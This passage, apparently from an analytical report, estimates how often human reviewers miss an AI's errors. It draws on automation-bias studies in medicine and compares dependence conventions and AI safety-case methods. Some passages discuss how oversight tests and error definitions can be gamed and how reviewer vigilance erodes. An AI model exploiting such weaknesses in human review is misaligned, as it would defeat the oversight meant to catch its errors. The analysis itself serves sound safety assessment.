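| Radiology, plain diagnosis | 25% | – | at least 0.28 (0.21–0.37) | at most 3.5 |
| Radiology, with reasoning | 20% | – | at least 0.30 (0.22–0.40) | at most 3.3 |
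| Radiology, list of five | 35% | – | at least 0.63 to 0.80 | at most 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Written cases, planted errors | 50% | – | about 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Fetal ultrasound | 12% | – | 0.70 to 0.76 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Breast screening, false alarms | 72% of marks | – | 0.55 (0.49–0.61) | 1.8 |
| Dictated notes | 64% of notes | – | about 0.12 | 8 |
| Mammograms, invented AI (2023) | 30% | – | 0.55 to 0.80 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
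| ECGs, planted errors (2003) | – | 0.43 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| ECGs, false atrial fibrillation | – | – | about 0.25 | 4 |

Every estimate of m is above 0.1, so a credit of 10 would have been slightly too high for the dictated notes and too high by a factor of at least 2.5 for everything else.

Only three of the studies give a miss rate without AI, and m was higher in all three. On the same cases, or the same kind of case, m was higher by 9 percentage points for the ECGs, 17 for the consultations and 18 for the dermatology questions. It was 37 points higher than the physicians' average over all the dermatology questions, which is what a tester would usually measure.

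None of the estimates reaches 1 either, so reviewers caught some errors in every setting, and most of them in a few. But with the fetal ultrasound scans and the list of five diagnoses, reviewers caught only a fifth to about a third of the AI's errors.

### What raises or lowers m

The largest difference in any randomised comparison of working AI systems came from how the AI presented its answer. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed the wrong diagnosis at least twice as often when it came first in a list of five as when it came with reasoning. They suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. Some of the difference may come from the cases, since GPT-4 got more of them wrong in the list format. Reasoning helped radiologists reject errors no better than a plain diagnosis did, but it led to the highest overall accuracy.

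Explanations and citations may make a wrong answer more convincing. When CORA was wrong, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where they judged that a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 where they judged that none did. Chanda and colleagues did not randomize the citations, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in themselves. Jabbour and colleagues randomized explanations and found that they made little difference. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with an explanation and 11.3 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

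A citation may not give reviewers the separate evidence needed to justify assuming less than complete dependence, because CORA chose the passages, and a passage about the right disease can still fail to support the answer.

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends, does not protect the final decision. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all did this, and they still gave up 35% of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. The procedure may have helped somewhat, but the study had no group that saw CORA's answer first for comparison. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion first with doctors who used it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but we can infer little about m from this, because accuracy over all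 cases combines those the AI got wrong with those it got right.

Experience lowers m but does not make it small. The most experienced radiologists in the 2023 mammogram experiment missed 55% of the wrong suggestions, against 80% for the least experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do. AI also helps people less when they already do well. In an exploratory analysis, Cusacovich and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 35 points among the weakest quarter of doctors and made no clear difference among the strongest. In the easiest quarter of cases, it lowered accuracy by about 8 points.

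According to the same review, people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This fits the breast-screening results, where readers failed to catch the AI's false alarms about masses twice as often as those about large calcium deposits. It would also explain why the miss rate for dictated notes is so low.

None of these experiments randomly varied the time available. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes for six cases, and m was still about 0.4. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper limit on time. Stein expects slow, document-based review to avoid the worst effects of time pressure but to cause other problems, such as reviewers losing skills they no longer practise.

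None of these studies varied how often the AI was wrong. Stein argues that people using a review tool that is right 95% of the time learn that checking is usually unnecessary, so the tool's most serious failures come after they have stopped checking. This is plausible and suggests that m rises over months of use, but nobody in these studies used the AI for months. Stein recommends inserting errors at intervals, without warning, and watching whether detection falls.

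Warnings help somewhat. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians evaluated six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the physicians needed the second opinion from other AIs or only a reminder to be careful.

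Adding more people may help less than expected. Stein cites experiments from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable for the result accepted wrong advice less often and missed fewer problems that the system had not flagged.

### How far the figures apply to real review

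In the language-model and image studies in the table, the AI was wrong in at least 12% of cases, compared with 2% in the running example. Errors are rarer in ordinary work, so m could be higher there than in the studies. But several of the researchers chose hard cases, which raises m in their studies because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and both will vary between workplaces.

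Participants also knew they were in a study. Most answered written or simulated cases, with no patient at risk and no other work waiting. The wrong ECG diagnoses are the clearest exception. Clinicians accepted a quarter of them, one of the lower rates in the table, but these all involved a single kind of error that doctors learn to recognise, on a tracing they can read themselves.

In most of the experiments, participants had to produce an answer and could use the AI's, whereas a reviewer receives a finished output and decides whether to approve it. Approving takes less effort than answering, which might make errors easier to miss. The breast-screening readers and the people who checked dictated notes did something closer to review, but their miss rates differed widely, at 0.55 and 0.12 respectively.

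The language models that doctors used in these studies were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama-4 Scout and ChatGPT-5.1, and the errors attributed to ChatGPT-5.1 were planted. None of these is a leading model of late 2026. A better model makes fewer errors, which lowers p_A, but the remaining errors may be the ones its users find hardest to see. These studies did not measure whether m rises or falls from one generation of models to the next.

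## How much pessimism each convention adds

In the running example, the most pessimistic convention gives an estimate 10 times as high as the most optimistic one. For two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases, it is 1,000 times as high. The pessimism factor puts these differences on one scale by dividing each convention's estimate by the independence product p_A × p_H. An estimate with a factor of 5 may still be too low, because the factor compares it with the estimate under independence, not with the true probability of joint failure.

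### The formula

The Fréchet upper limit is the smaller of the two failure rates, so its pessimism factor is:

min(p_A, p_H) / (p_A × p_H) = 1 / max(p_A, p_H)

When the dependence is unknown, the upper bound on the chance that both fail is the smaller of the two failure rates. Dividing that bound by the independence product leaves 1 divided by the larger rate. In the running example the larger rate is the reviewer's 0.10, so the factor is 10. When both rates are 0.001, it is 1,000. Ferson and colleagues give an example with rates of 0.001 and 0.002, where the chance of both events can be as high as 0.001, or 500 times the independence product.

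If the AI in the running example improves from a 2% error rate to 0.2%, the factor stays at 10 because the reviewer's error rate is still the higher of the two. If the reviewer instead improves from 10% to 3%, the factor rises to 33 because the independence product falls while the Fréchet limit stays at 2%.

Most of the other conventions in effect assume a value for the conditional miss rate m, and their factor is that value divided by p_H. The table uses the same settings as earlier sections, with the beta factor applied to the smaller rate.

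| Convention | p_A = 0.02, p_H = 0.10 | Pessimism factor | Both rates 0.001 | Pessimism factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence product | 0.002 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| THERP, low dependence | 0.0029 | 1.5 | 0.000051 | 51 |
| THERP, moderate | 0.0046 | 2.3 | 0.00014 | 140 |
| THERP, high | 0.011 | 5.5 | 0.0005 | 500 |
| Complete dependence, or Fréchet limit | 0.02 | 10 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Cap of 0.1 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 |
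| Beta factor of 0.1 | 0.0038 | 1.9 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Floor of 0.00001 | 0.002 (no effect) | 1 | 0.00001 | 10 |

The estimates lie close together in the running example because the reviewer already misses 10% of errors. Raising that rate to 100% would multiply the independence estimate by 10, so no assumption about positive dependence can increase it by more than that.

The conventions can add far more pessimism when both rates are 0.001. Low dependence adds about 0.05 to the reviewer's miss rate whether that rate is 0.10 or 0.001, which raises the first by about half and multiplies the second by about 50. At 0.001, the estimate depends almost entirely on the convention's constant, such as 0.05 for low dependence or 0.1 for the cap, and hardly at all on what testers learned about the reviewer.

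The right-hand half of the table rarely applies to human reviewers. A reviewer would have to catch about 3,000 planted errors without a miss to support a miss rate of 0.001. The doctors in the dermatology study got 29% of questions wrong without AI, and the largest possible factor for a reviewer with that error rate is 3.4. Several of these conventions began with engineered components, for which rates of 0.001 are more typical.

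### Comparing the estimates with measured miss rates

Each convention has a break-even m, the conditional miss rate at which its estimate is correct. The break-even m equals the estimate divided by p_A. If the true m is higher, the convention understates the risk.

The lung pathology trial's 12 harmful observations are not enough to calculate a miss rate, but *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* also reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), close to the running example's rate. The pathologists' final diagnosis was right in 26 of those 120, so the miss rate m was 94/120, or 0.78.

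Without the AI, the same eight pathologists were wrong in 16.8% of readings. Multiplying the two error rates gives a joint error rate of 0.4%, but the AI and the pathologist were both wrong in 1.8% of readings. Assuming complete dependence gives 2.3%, only about 1.3 times the observed rate. Most of the overlap came from shared difficulty. In 81 of the 93 readings where the final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Since eight people read every case, the 120 readings where the AI was wrong may come from as few as 15 cases, which makes the 0.78 (93 of 120) less certain.

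The next table applies four measured values of m to the running example. Each figure is the convention's estimate divided by the true joint failure probability, so a figure below 1 means the convention understates that probability.

| Convention | Break-even m | m = 0.12 (dictated notes) | m = 0.25 (ECGs) | m = 0.55 (breast screening) | m = 0.78 (lung pathology) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence product, or cap of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
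| THERP, low dependence | 0.145 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| THERP, moderate | 0.23 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| THERP, high | 0.55 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Complete dependence, or Fréchet limit | 1 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The floor of 0.00001 would equal the risk at an m of 0.0005, far below any measured value, so it never helps here. The cap of 0.1 understates the risk in all four columns. Assuming complete dependence overstates it in all four, but by less than a factor of 2 wherever reviewers miss more than half of the AI's errors, as they did in most of the studies.

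These columns may make the milder conventions look worse than they are. The participants in many studies missed far more than 10% of errors when working alone, so a reviewer who misses 10% might also do better than they did when the AI is wrong. A rough correction is to calculate the weight on certain failure in THERP's formula from each study's results, as Yang and Park did for their student operators. The weight is 0.16 for the ECG study with planted errors, 0.52 for the dermatology questions, 0.74 for lung pathology, and 0.41 for Shi and colleagues' committees, who never saw the AI's answers. THERP uses 0.14 for moderate dependence and 0.5 for high.

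For a reviewer who misses 10% of errors when working alone, the weights from the three studies of people using AI give m values of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.77. Harm would then get through in 0.5% to 1.5% of the running example's cases. The estimate for moderate dependence, 0.46%, is just below that range, and the estimate for high dependence, 1.1%, is inside it. This calculation assumes that THERP's formula describes how people depend on an AI, which nobody has tested.

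No constant will suit every review process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Reviewers also differ in how often they follow wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy did so less than half as often as members of the general public. An organisation that applies one convention to all its review processes may overstate the risk of some and understate the risk of others.

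These figures cover only missed AI errors. In the lung pathology trial, 8.3% of the final diagnoses made with AI help were wrong, and in roughly three quarters of those the AI had been right. Assuming complete dependence gave a conservative bound of 2.3% on missed AI errors, but the total error rate was more than three times that.

### How pessimism accumulates

Analysts often add caution at several points in one calculation. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) criticises this habit in American cancer regulation. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the analyst doubles each one to be safe, the result is 2⁵ = 32 times too high. Each doubling looks reasonable alone, and policy makers usually see only the final figure.

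Multiplying upper confidence limits adds pessimism in the same way. If an analyst multiplies several upper 95% limits together, the true product exceeds the result less than 5% of the time, because all the inputs would have to be unusually high at once. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) calculates the effect for lognormal uncertainty, in which an estimate is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. The product of the 95% limits is a 99% limit for two equally uncertain inputs and a 99.99% limit for five.

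Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares two measures of the excess, the percentile that the result really represents and the ratio of the result to the correct limit. Cullen finds that the effect is large in some cases and slight in others. It is slight in the running example, where testers found 20 errors in 1,000 AI outputs and the reviewer missed 10 of 100 planted errors. The upper 95% limits on the AI's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate are about 0.029 and 0.164, and their product is 0.0048. If both uncertainties are treated as lognormal, a correct 95% limit on the product would be about 0.0037, so the excess is a factor of 1.3.

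The product of the limits is still less than half the true risk if m is 0.55, because it leaves out dependence. Further caution can then carry the estimate well past the truth:

| Assumptions | Calculation | Estimate | Compared with the independence product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates, independent failures | 0.02 × 0.10 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Upper limits on both rates | 0.029 × 0.164 | 0.0048 | 2.4 |
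| The same, with high dependence | 0.029 × 0.58 | 0.017 | 8 |
| Upper limit on the AI's rate, complete dependence | 0.029 × 1 | 0.029 | 15 |
| AI error rate on its hardest cases, complete dependence | 0.08 × 1 | 0.08 | 40 |

The last row uses the 8% from the earlier example with easy and hard cases. If m is really 0.55 and the mixture of cases is unchanged, the true risk is 0.011, so the final estimate is about seven times the true risk. An analyst might have good reasons for each assumption, but someone who sees only the 0.08 can't tell how much of it is margin.

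Pessimism about the reviewer has a limited effect on the result, because m can't exceed 1. Once the analyst assumes complete dependence, the confidence limit on the reviewer's miss rate has no effect, but pessimism about the AI's error rate always multiplies the result. Adding safeguards makes the Fréchet limit more pessimistic. For example, a second reviewer who also misses 10% of errors raises the limit's pessimism factor from 10 to 100.

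Doubts add up more slowly when an argument needs all its claims to be true. A claim that review works might depend on the AI's measured error rate being right, the planted errors being realistic and the reviewers opening the source documents. The doubt about the whole argument can't exceed the sum of the doubts about its parts, however the parts are related. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to seven components of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Being 95% confident in the conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether one adds the doubts or multiplies the confidences.

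The two methods give nearly the same result because they differ only by the small chance that several claims are false at once. But if a single flaw accounted for all seven doubts, the real doubt would be 0.7%, and the sum of 4.9% would be seven times too high. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes the method Barrett and colleagues used, calls the addition rule sound "though often highly conservative".

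### What the pessimism costs

Suppose a hospital will use an AI system only if harmful outputs get past review in at most 1.5% of cases. In the running example with m at 0.55, the true rate is 1.1%, and the review stops 90 of the 200 harmful outputs in every 10,000 cases. An analyst who assumes complete dependence reports 2%, as if the review stopped none of them, and recommends rejecting the system.

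The same assumption can also make an organisation careless. If the estimate is 2% with or without the reviewer, dismissing the reviewer appears to add no risk, but it would let 90 more harmful outputs through. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, describes a similar reversal in statistics. It finds that no single set of starting assumptions is the worst case for every question. Assumptions chosen to be the worst case for a car's expected failure rate are too optimistic for judging how confident to be that the rate is below some limit.

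Pessimism can also lead an organisation to choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose the organisation can make only one of two improvements. An automatic check would catch 20% of the AI errors that the reviewer catches and 20% of those the reviewer misses. Giving the reviewer a separate source of evidence would lower m from 0.55 to 0.25.

| | Estimate under complete dependence | True risk |
|---|---|---|
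| No improvement | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Automatic check | 0.016 | 0.0088 |
| Separate source for the reviewer | 0.020 | 0.005 |

An analyst who relies on the estimate buys the automatic check, although the separate source would remove almost three times as much harm. The cap of 0.1 has the same defect, because an estimate based on it also doesn't change when the reviewer improves.

Comparisons between whole systems go wrong in a similar way. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, one twice as dangerous as the other. If regulators overestimate the danger of the worse one by a factor of 2 and the safer one by a factor of 10, the safer one looks two and a half times as dangerous. They argue that regulators exaggerate the most uncertain risks the most, and therefore regulate them the most. A reviewed AI system has an uncertain m, while testers can directly measure the risk of an unreviewed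 one. A system whose AI errs in 2% of cases and whose reviewer misses a quarter of those errors would look worse than an unreviewed AI that errs in 1% of cases, although it does half as much harm.

They recommend using the expected value instead, which is the average of the possible risks weighted by their probabilities. As an example, they ask which of two chemicals a person should prefer. One carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. The other has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The second has an expected risk of 1 in 20,000, half that of the first, though cautious people may pick the first. For an AI reviewer, an analyst might give a 50% chance to an m of 0.25, 40% to 0.55 and 10% to 1. The average is 0.445, which makes the expected risk in the running example 0.0089.

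Nichols and Zeckhauser also warn that policy makers who know estimates are inflated will discount them by different amounts. Organisations might discount a reported 2% in the same way, particularly if experience suggests that the reviewer catches many errors.

### The case for erring on the safe side

Someone has to choose the weights in an expected value, and for human review that person often works for the organisation that wants to use the AI. Reclassifying a reviewer from high to low dependence cuts the running example's estimate from 0.011 to 0.0029 without any new test. Assuming complete dependence removes this choice, because the estimate then depends only on the AI's error rate. Presley and colleagues criticise floors but accept a related argument for them, that nuclear analysts' methods for assessing dependence vary so widely in approach and quality that regulators may have little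 confidence in a very low result.

Defenders of pessimism also appeal to the limits of knowledge. Some members of a US National Academies committee on how the Environmental Protection Agency should choose its default assumptions wanted each default to be scientifically plausible and conservative, so that it tends to protect public health when the science is uncertain. Complete dependence isn't a plausible description of most reviewers, but it is closer to the measured rates than the cap. When m is 0.55, complete dependence overstates the risk by a factor of 1.8, while the cap understates it by a factor of 5.5.

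The exaggeration is also smaller here than in the cases that worried Nichols and Zeckhauser. They cite a study of a dry-cleaning fluid in which the estimated cancer risk varied by a factor of 35,000, depending on which of two values was used for each of three factors. Assuming complete dependence overstates the risk by a factor of 1/m, which is about 8 at the lowest measured m and below 2 at most of the others. A regulator might reasonably accept that much exaggeration to avoid arguing about m in every application. The same rule is harder to justify for two well-engineered safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases, since it could overstate the risk of both failing a thousandfold.

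Overestimating the failure rate is safe only if rejecting the AI is safe. Suppose the hospital's staff make harmful errors in 5% of cases when working without the AI. Rejecting a system with a true rate of 1.1%, because the estimate was 2% and the limit 1.5%, leaves patients with more than four times as many errors. The hospital could avoid this by comparing the 2% estimate with the staff's 5% instead of the 1.5% limit. The AI then has the lower rate even under complete dependence, and the analyst doesn't need to estimate m.

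A simple rule is also only partly protected against manipulation. Under complete dependence, a developer who wants a lower estimate has to lower p_A. The developer can do this by improving the AI, but also by testing it on easier cases or counting fewer errors as ones that matter. Regulators would need to control the test cases and the definition of an error as strictly as the formula. A simple rule can also err in either direction. Complete dependence errs toward overestimating joint failure, while the cap of 0.1, which is just as easy to apply, errs toward underestimating it.

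## How AI safety arguments treat human review

Safety arguments for AI systems have no agreed rule for combining an AI's failures with a reviewer's. Some writers multiply the two failure rates. Others assume the worst case until someone has tested the reviewer. Still others measure the person and the AI together, which avoids combining separate rates.

### Multiplying the miss rates

The table lists Radpour's three products for laboratory hazards next to the Fréchet upper limits for the same rates. Gains are in percentage points, relative to the person working alone.

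| Situation | Person misses | AI misses | Product | Upper limit | Gain by the product | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person, weak AI | 20% | 40% | 8% | 20% | 12 | 0 |
| Ordinary person, average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% | 20% | 14 | 0 |
| Tired person on a night shift, average AI | 50% | 30% | 15% | 30% | 35 | 20 |

The largest gain is also the best supported. A tired person misses more than the AI does, so even if every hazard the AI misses also gets past the person, the pair misses 30% instead of 50%. For the ordinary person the limits guarantee nothing, and a weak AI looks no worse than an average one. (All this supposes that the person looks just as carefully with the AI present and acts on its warnings.)

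How much of the remaining gain is real depends on how much human and AI errors overlap. Radpour expects little overlap because people and language models fail for different reasons. People get tired, develop tunnel vision in an emergency and grow used to risky habits, and language models do not. This is a good reason to doubt complete dependence, but it doesn't show independence, because different causes can lead to failures on the same cases. Radpour mentions a 2023 laboratory explosion in which people overlooked a build-up of static electricity. Static is invisible to people, and it may also be missing from the description of the experiment given to the AI.

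Radpour does not measure the overlap, but two of the paper's figures allow a rough check. In one set of hospital studies, diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when doctors had AI support. If the errors were independent and the doctors took all of the AI's good advice and none of its bad advice, the AI must have been wrong in 12/22, or 55%, of cases. By the same reasoning, a 37% fall in misdiagnoses in emergency medicine would mean an AI that was wrong 63% of the time. The AIs were probably more accurate than that, and the doctors either made many of the same errors or ignored some of the AIs' correct suggestions. In either case, multiplying the error rates would have given too low an estimate of the combined error rate.

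In tests by Shi and colleagues, the AI model was wrong on 59% of the items that the human committees got wrong. If Radpour's average AI missed 59% of the hazards that an ordinary person misses, the pair would miss about 12% of hazards rather than 6%. Adding the AI would then reduce the miss rate by 8 points instead of 14, which still supports using it.

The gain could still disappear if people looked less carefully because the AI was there. If the errors were independent, the person's miss rate could rise from 20% of hazards to 67% before the pair did worse than the person had done alone. With the 59% overlap, it could rise only to 34%. Radpour accepts that the benefit depends on people cross-checking the AI's prompts and acting on them.

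The claim that errors are "largely uncorrelated" covers only an AI that advises or audits. The benchmark's creators had warned about other uses, particularly designing experiments and running them autonomously. An auditing AI checks for hazards that would exist without it, but an AI that designs the experiment can create them. The person who might catch these hazards starts from the AI's plan, which makes it much easier to defer to the AI uncritically. More than 30% of the researchers surveyed for the benchmark had moderate to high trust in the models' suggestions. Radpour considers this a reasonable hedge against people's own fallibility, but the same trust could lead them to accept a bad plan. Multiplying the human and AI failure rates is therefore easier to defend when an AI checks people than when a person checks an AI.

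### Assuming the worst until somebody tests the reviewer

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding whether an organisation should put an AI system into use. It is a preprint by an independent researcher, who acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the framework improves decisions.

The framework doesn't count a person's involvement as a safeguard until testers have planted errors in the work, at a realistic workload, and recorded how many the reviewer detects, how often the reviewer defers to the AI or intervenes wrongly, and how quickly problems reach someone who can act. If the reviewer can't block or reverse the AI's action, the claim that oversight works fails outright. Where the possible harm is serious, a team's test of its own reviewers doesn't count. An untested claim has the status "unresolved", which the framework never treats as safe. An untested reviewer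 therefore gets no credit, the same as if human and AI failures were completely dependent.

Srivastava applies the Fréchet bounds to two safeguards unless someone has demonstrated that their failures are independent, which requires a test with both safeguards degraded. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, the organisation has to allow for both failing together up to 10% of the time. Multiplying the two rates, which assumes they are independent, gives 2%.

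However, these bounds don't protect against dependence between the AI and its reviewer. Srivastava calculates expected loss as the chance that the AI fails, times the chance that the failure leads to harm despite the safeguards, times the average severity. The reviewer's performance belongs in the middle term as the conditional miss rate m, which the planted errors are supposed to measure. If the reviewer in the running example misses 10 of 100 planted errors, the framework's upper confidence limit of about 0.18 gives a joint failure probability of 0.0036. But if the reviewer misses 55% of the AI's own errors, the true figure is 0.011, three times as high. Testing at a realistic workload would detect the effects of tiredness and, if the planted errors sit in the AI's output, deference. It would detect shared difficulty only if the planted errors were as hard to spot as the AI's own.

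Srivastava also suggests running the same tests with a safeguard switched on and off. In an invented example, 12 of 40 AI failures cause harm without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it, which looks like a 24-fold reduction. The paper divides the highest plausible rate with the safeguard by the lowest plausible rate without it and gets 0.41, so it credits the safeguard with only about a 2.4-fold reduction. The 120 tests therefore support only a tenth of the apparent reduction, even though this method requires no assumption about dependence.

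Srivastava splits a reviewer's success into detecting the failure, acting in time and containing the damage. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have, the reviewer stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of failures, for a credit of 3.7.

That calculation assumes that the reviewer is as good at stopping harmful errors as harmless ones. Suppose 50 of 200 AI errors would cause harm, and the reviewer stops 26 of those and 120 of the other 150. The reviewer still stops 73% of all errors, but 48% of the harmful ones get through, nearly twice the share the formula predicts. This could easily happen, since minor errors are often the most visible. The code-review experiment described earlier also suggests this.

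Srivastava gives a worked example, with invented counts, of a customer-service AI that can issue refunds. A person still approves large refunds, but the safety argument relies on a separate program that rejects any refund over the limit, whatever the AI requests. In the first test, none of 25 forced attempts got past this program, but 25 attempts were too few to show a failure rate below the chosen threshold of 10%. After engineers added a new control, none of 60 attempts got through, which was enough. Nobody tests the human approver, and the argument doesn't rely on that person's review. Testing a program 60 times is easier than testing a person 60 times, so rules like these will probably give reviewers less credit, even where the reviewers are good.

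The framework also cancels evidence when something it depends on changes, for example after a major update to the AI model. But this works only if each test record lists what it depends on. A team that thinks of the miss rate as a fact about the reviewer might list the reviewer's training and screen layout but leave out the model. The evidence would then still count after an update that made the AI's errors harder to spot.

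Srivastava concedes that an unsafe system could satisfy every rule, and that testing reviewers with planted errors is expensive and can be gamed. An organisation could, for instance, plant obvious errors or warn reviewers that a test is coming.

### Measuring the person and the AI together

In the tender-evaluation safety case described earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of two human scorers. The two scorers settle any discrepancy by discussion or with a third person's help. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* compares the new pair with two human scorers instead of multiplying or bounding failure probabilities. Because tenders have no definitive correct score, the researchers measured inconsistency on 200 synthetic tenders. The rate was 2.8% for the new pair and 3.0% for two people.

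This answers one question without any assumption about dependence. On these tenders, the AI disagreed with a person about as often as a second person did. It leaves open how often both were wrong. If a decision can only be right or wrong, two reviewers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so:

disagreement rate = p_A + p_H − 2 × joint failure probability

The same disagreement rate is compatible with very different amounts of harm:

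| Error rate of each | Both wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 2.8% |

At fixed error rates, an AI and a person disagree less often when they share more errors. With the running example's rates and working separately, they would disagree in 11.6% of cases if their errors were independent and in 8% if every AI error coincided with one of the person's. Harm would be ten times as frequent in the second case, even though the agreement figures would look better.

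The designers addressed part of this problem by giving GPT-4o no past evaluations to learn from, because copying earlier scores would have inflated its agreement with people. But GPT-4o and the human reviewer still read the same bid and apply the same scoring guide, so an ambiguous rule could mislead both.

The arrangement in use may also differ from the trial, in which each reviewer assessed the tenders independently. The system is meant to give the remaining human reviewer structured assessments and justifications, and a reviewer who reads these first may start to follow them. Disagreements would then become rarer, and fewer bids would reach the third person who might find a mistake. The paper recommends monitoring agreement after adoption, but this would warn of the problem only if the organisation investigated unexpectedly high agreement as well as low.

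The results are also weaker than they look. The gap between the two arrangements, 0.2 percentage points, is less than one tender in 200. The researchers report 95% confidence that the inconsistency rate is below their 5% limit. But 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, so they must have averaged over something smaller than whole tenders, such as individual scores. If each tender counted as one trial, five or six inconsistent tenders would give a 95% upper limit of about 5.2% or 5.8%, both above 5%. The paper also defines the 5% in one place as the largest acceptable difference between the two arrangements and in another as a limit on inconsistency itself. Under the first definition, a person and an AI could disagree in nearly 8% of cases and still pass.

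Testing the human and AI as a unit is still worthwhile, because it is the only way to catch failures that arise from how people work together. Habli and colleagues want a safety case to cover the whole system, with evidence for human oversight as for any other control. They warn that oversight can fail because the AI's reasoning is opaque or because staff don't feel safe disagreeing with it. A test in which reviewers mark errors privately would not reveal the second problem, because a nurse might mark a wrong dose in the test but say nothing about it at work. A useful test therefore has to count the errors that reach the patient.

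### Adding up doubts in a safety case

A related problem arises in judging how confident to be in a safety case, because the claims in an argument can also depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues consider the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days, allowing one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for shutdown. They assign illustrative confidences of 0.6 to 0.9 to the seven parts of the argument. Multiplying these confidences gives 0.17. Adding up the doubts (one minus each confidence) gives 1.5, and subtracting that from one gives a negative number, which they round up to zero.

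Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume the claims are independent, but the addition rule doesn't. Its result is a Fréchet lower limit on the combined confidence, and the upper limit is the confidence in the weakest part, 0.6. They point out that the same budget, staff and research may support all three activities, and that their calculation ignores this. If those shared causes make the claims true or false together, the correct combined confidence is above 0.17 and could approach 0.6. Ignoring positive dependence is therefore cautious here and for a chain of unchecked steps, but optimistic for a review.

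A safety argument that relies on human review can succeed if either of two claims is true. Suppose an analyst is 80% confident that the AI is reliable enough without review and, based on separate tests of the reviewer, 70% confident that review would be good enough even if the AI weren't. If the doubts about the two claims are independent, the chance that both are justified is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the analyst can be 94% confident that at least one claim is true. If the doubts may coincide, only the original 80% is guaranteed. Radpour's example of an ordinary person and an average AI uses the same figures.

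Barrett and colleagues apply two methods, neither of which has a rule for such either-or arguments. They suggest allowing a higher confidence when two lines of evidence rest on sufficiently different mechanisms, without saying how much higher. They follow Assurance 2.0, which also lets analysts adjust a result by hand, but they call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective. More elaborate tools, such as networks of linked probabilities, can represent the dependence, but somebody has to supply the conditional probabilities, which for human review means supplying m.

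They acknowledge that their arithmetic also tends to give more thorough cases lower scores, because every additional uncertain claim lowers the calculated confidence. A developer who lists the conditions a review depends on, such as reviewers having time and opening the source documents, would score lower than one who only asserts that review works.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for the most advanced AI models from the standpoint of older industries. They argue that research on these cases concentrates on the moment of release, when a developer argues that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They say aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and testing is only one step. Their objection applies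 strongly to human review, because a test at release can't measure the gradual loss of vigilance that Stein expects.

They also oppose turning safety arguments into rigid standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit its system and setting. By that reasoning, a standard credit of 10 for human review would be a mistake even if 10 were a typical value.

### Official texts on supervising AI

In March 2026 Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, received a report it had commissioned on how the nuclear industry could safely adopt AI. The report, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), is consultants' advice, not ONR policy. It says that human oversight should match the risk, and that AI is probably not an option for some highly critical functions. Its section on supervision discusses the factors that matter, mainly the importance of the function, the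 AI's autonomy and the interface design, without giving probabilities.

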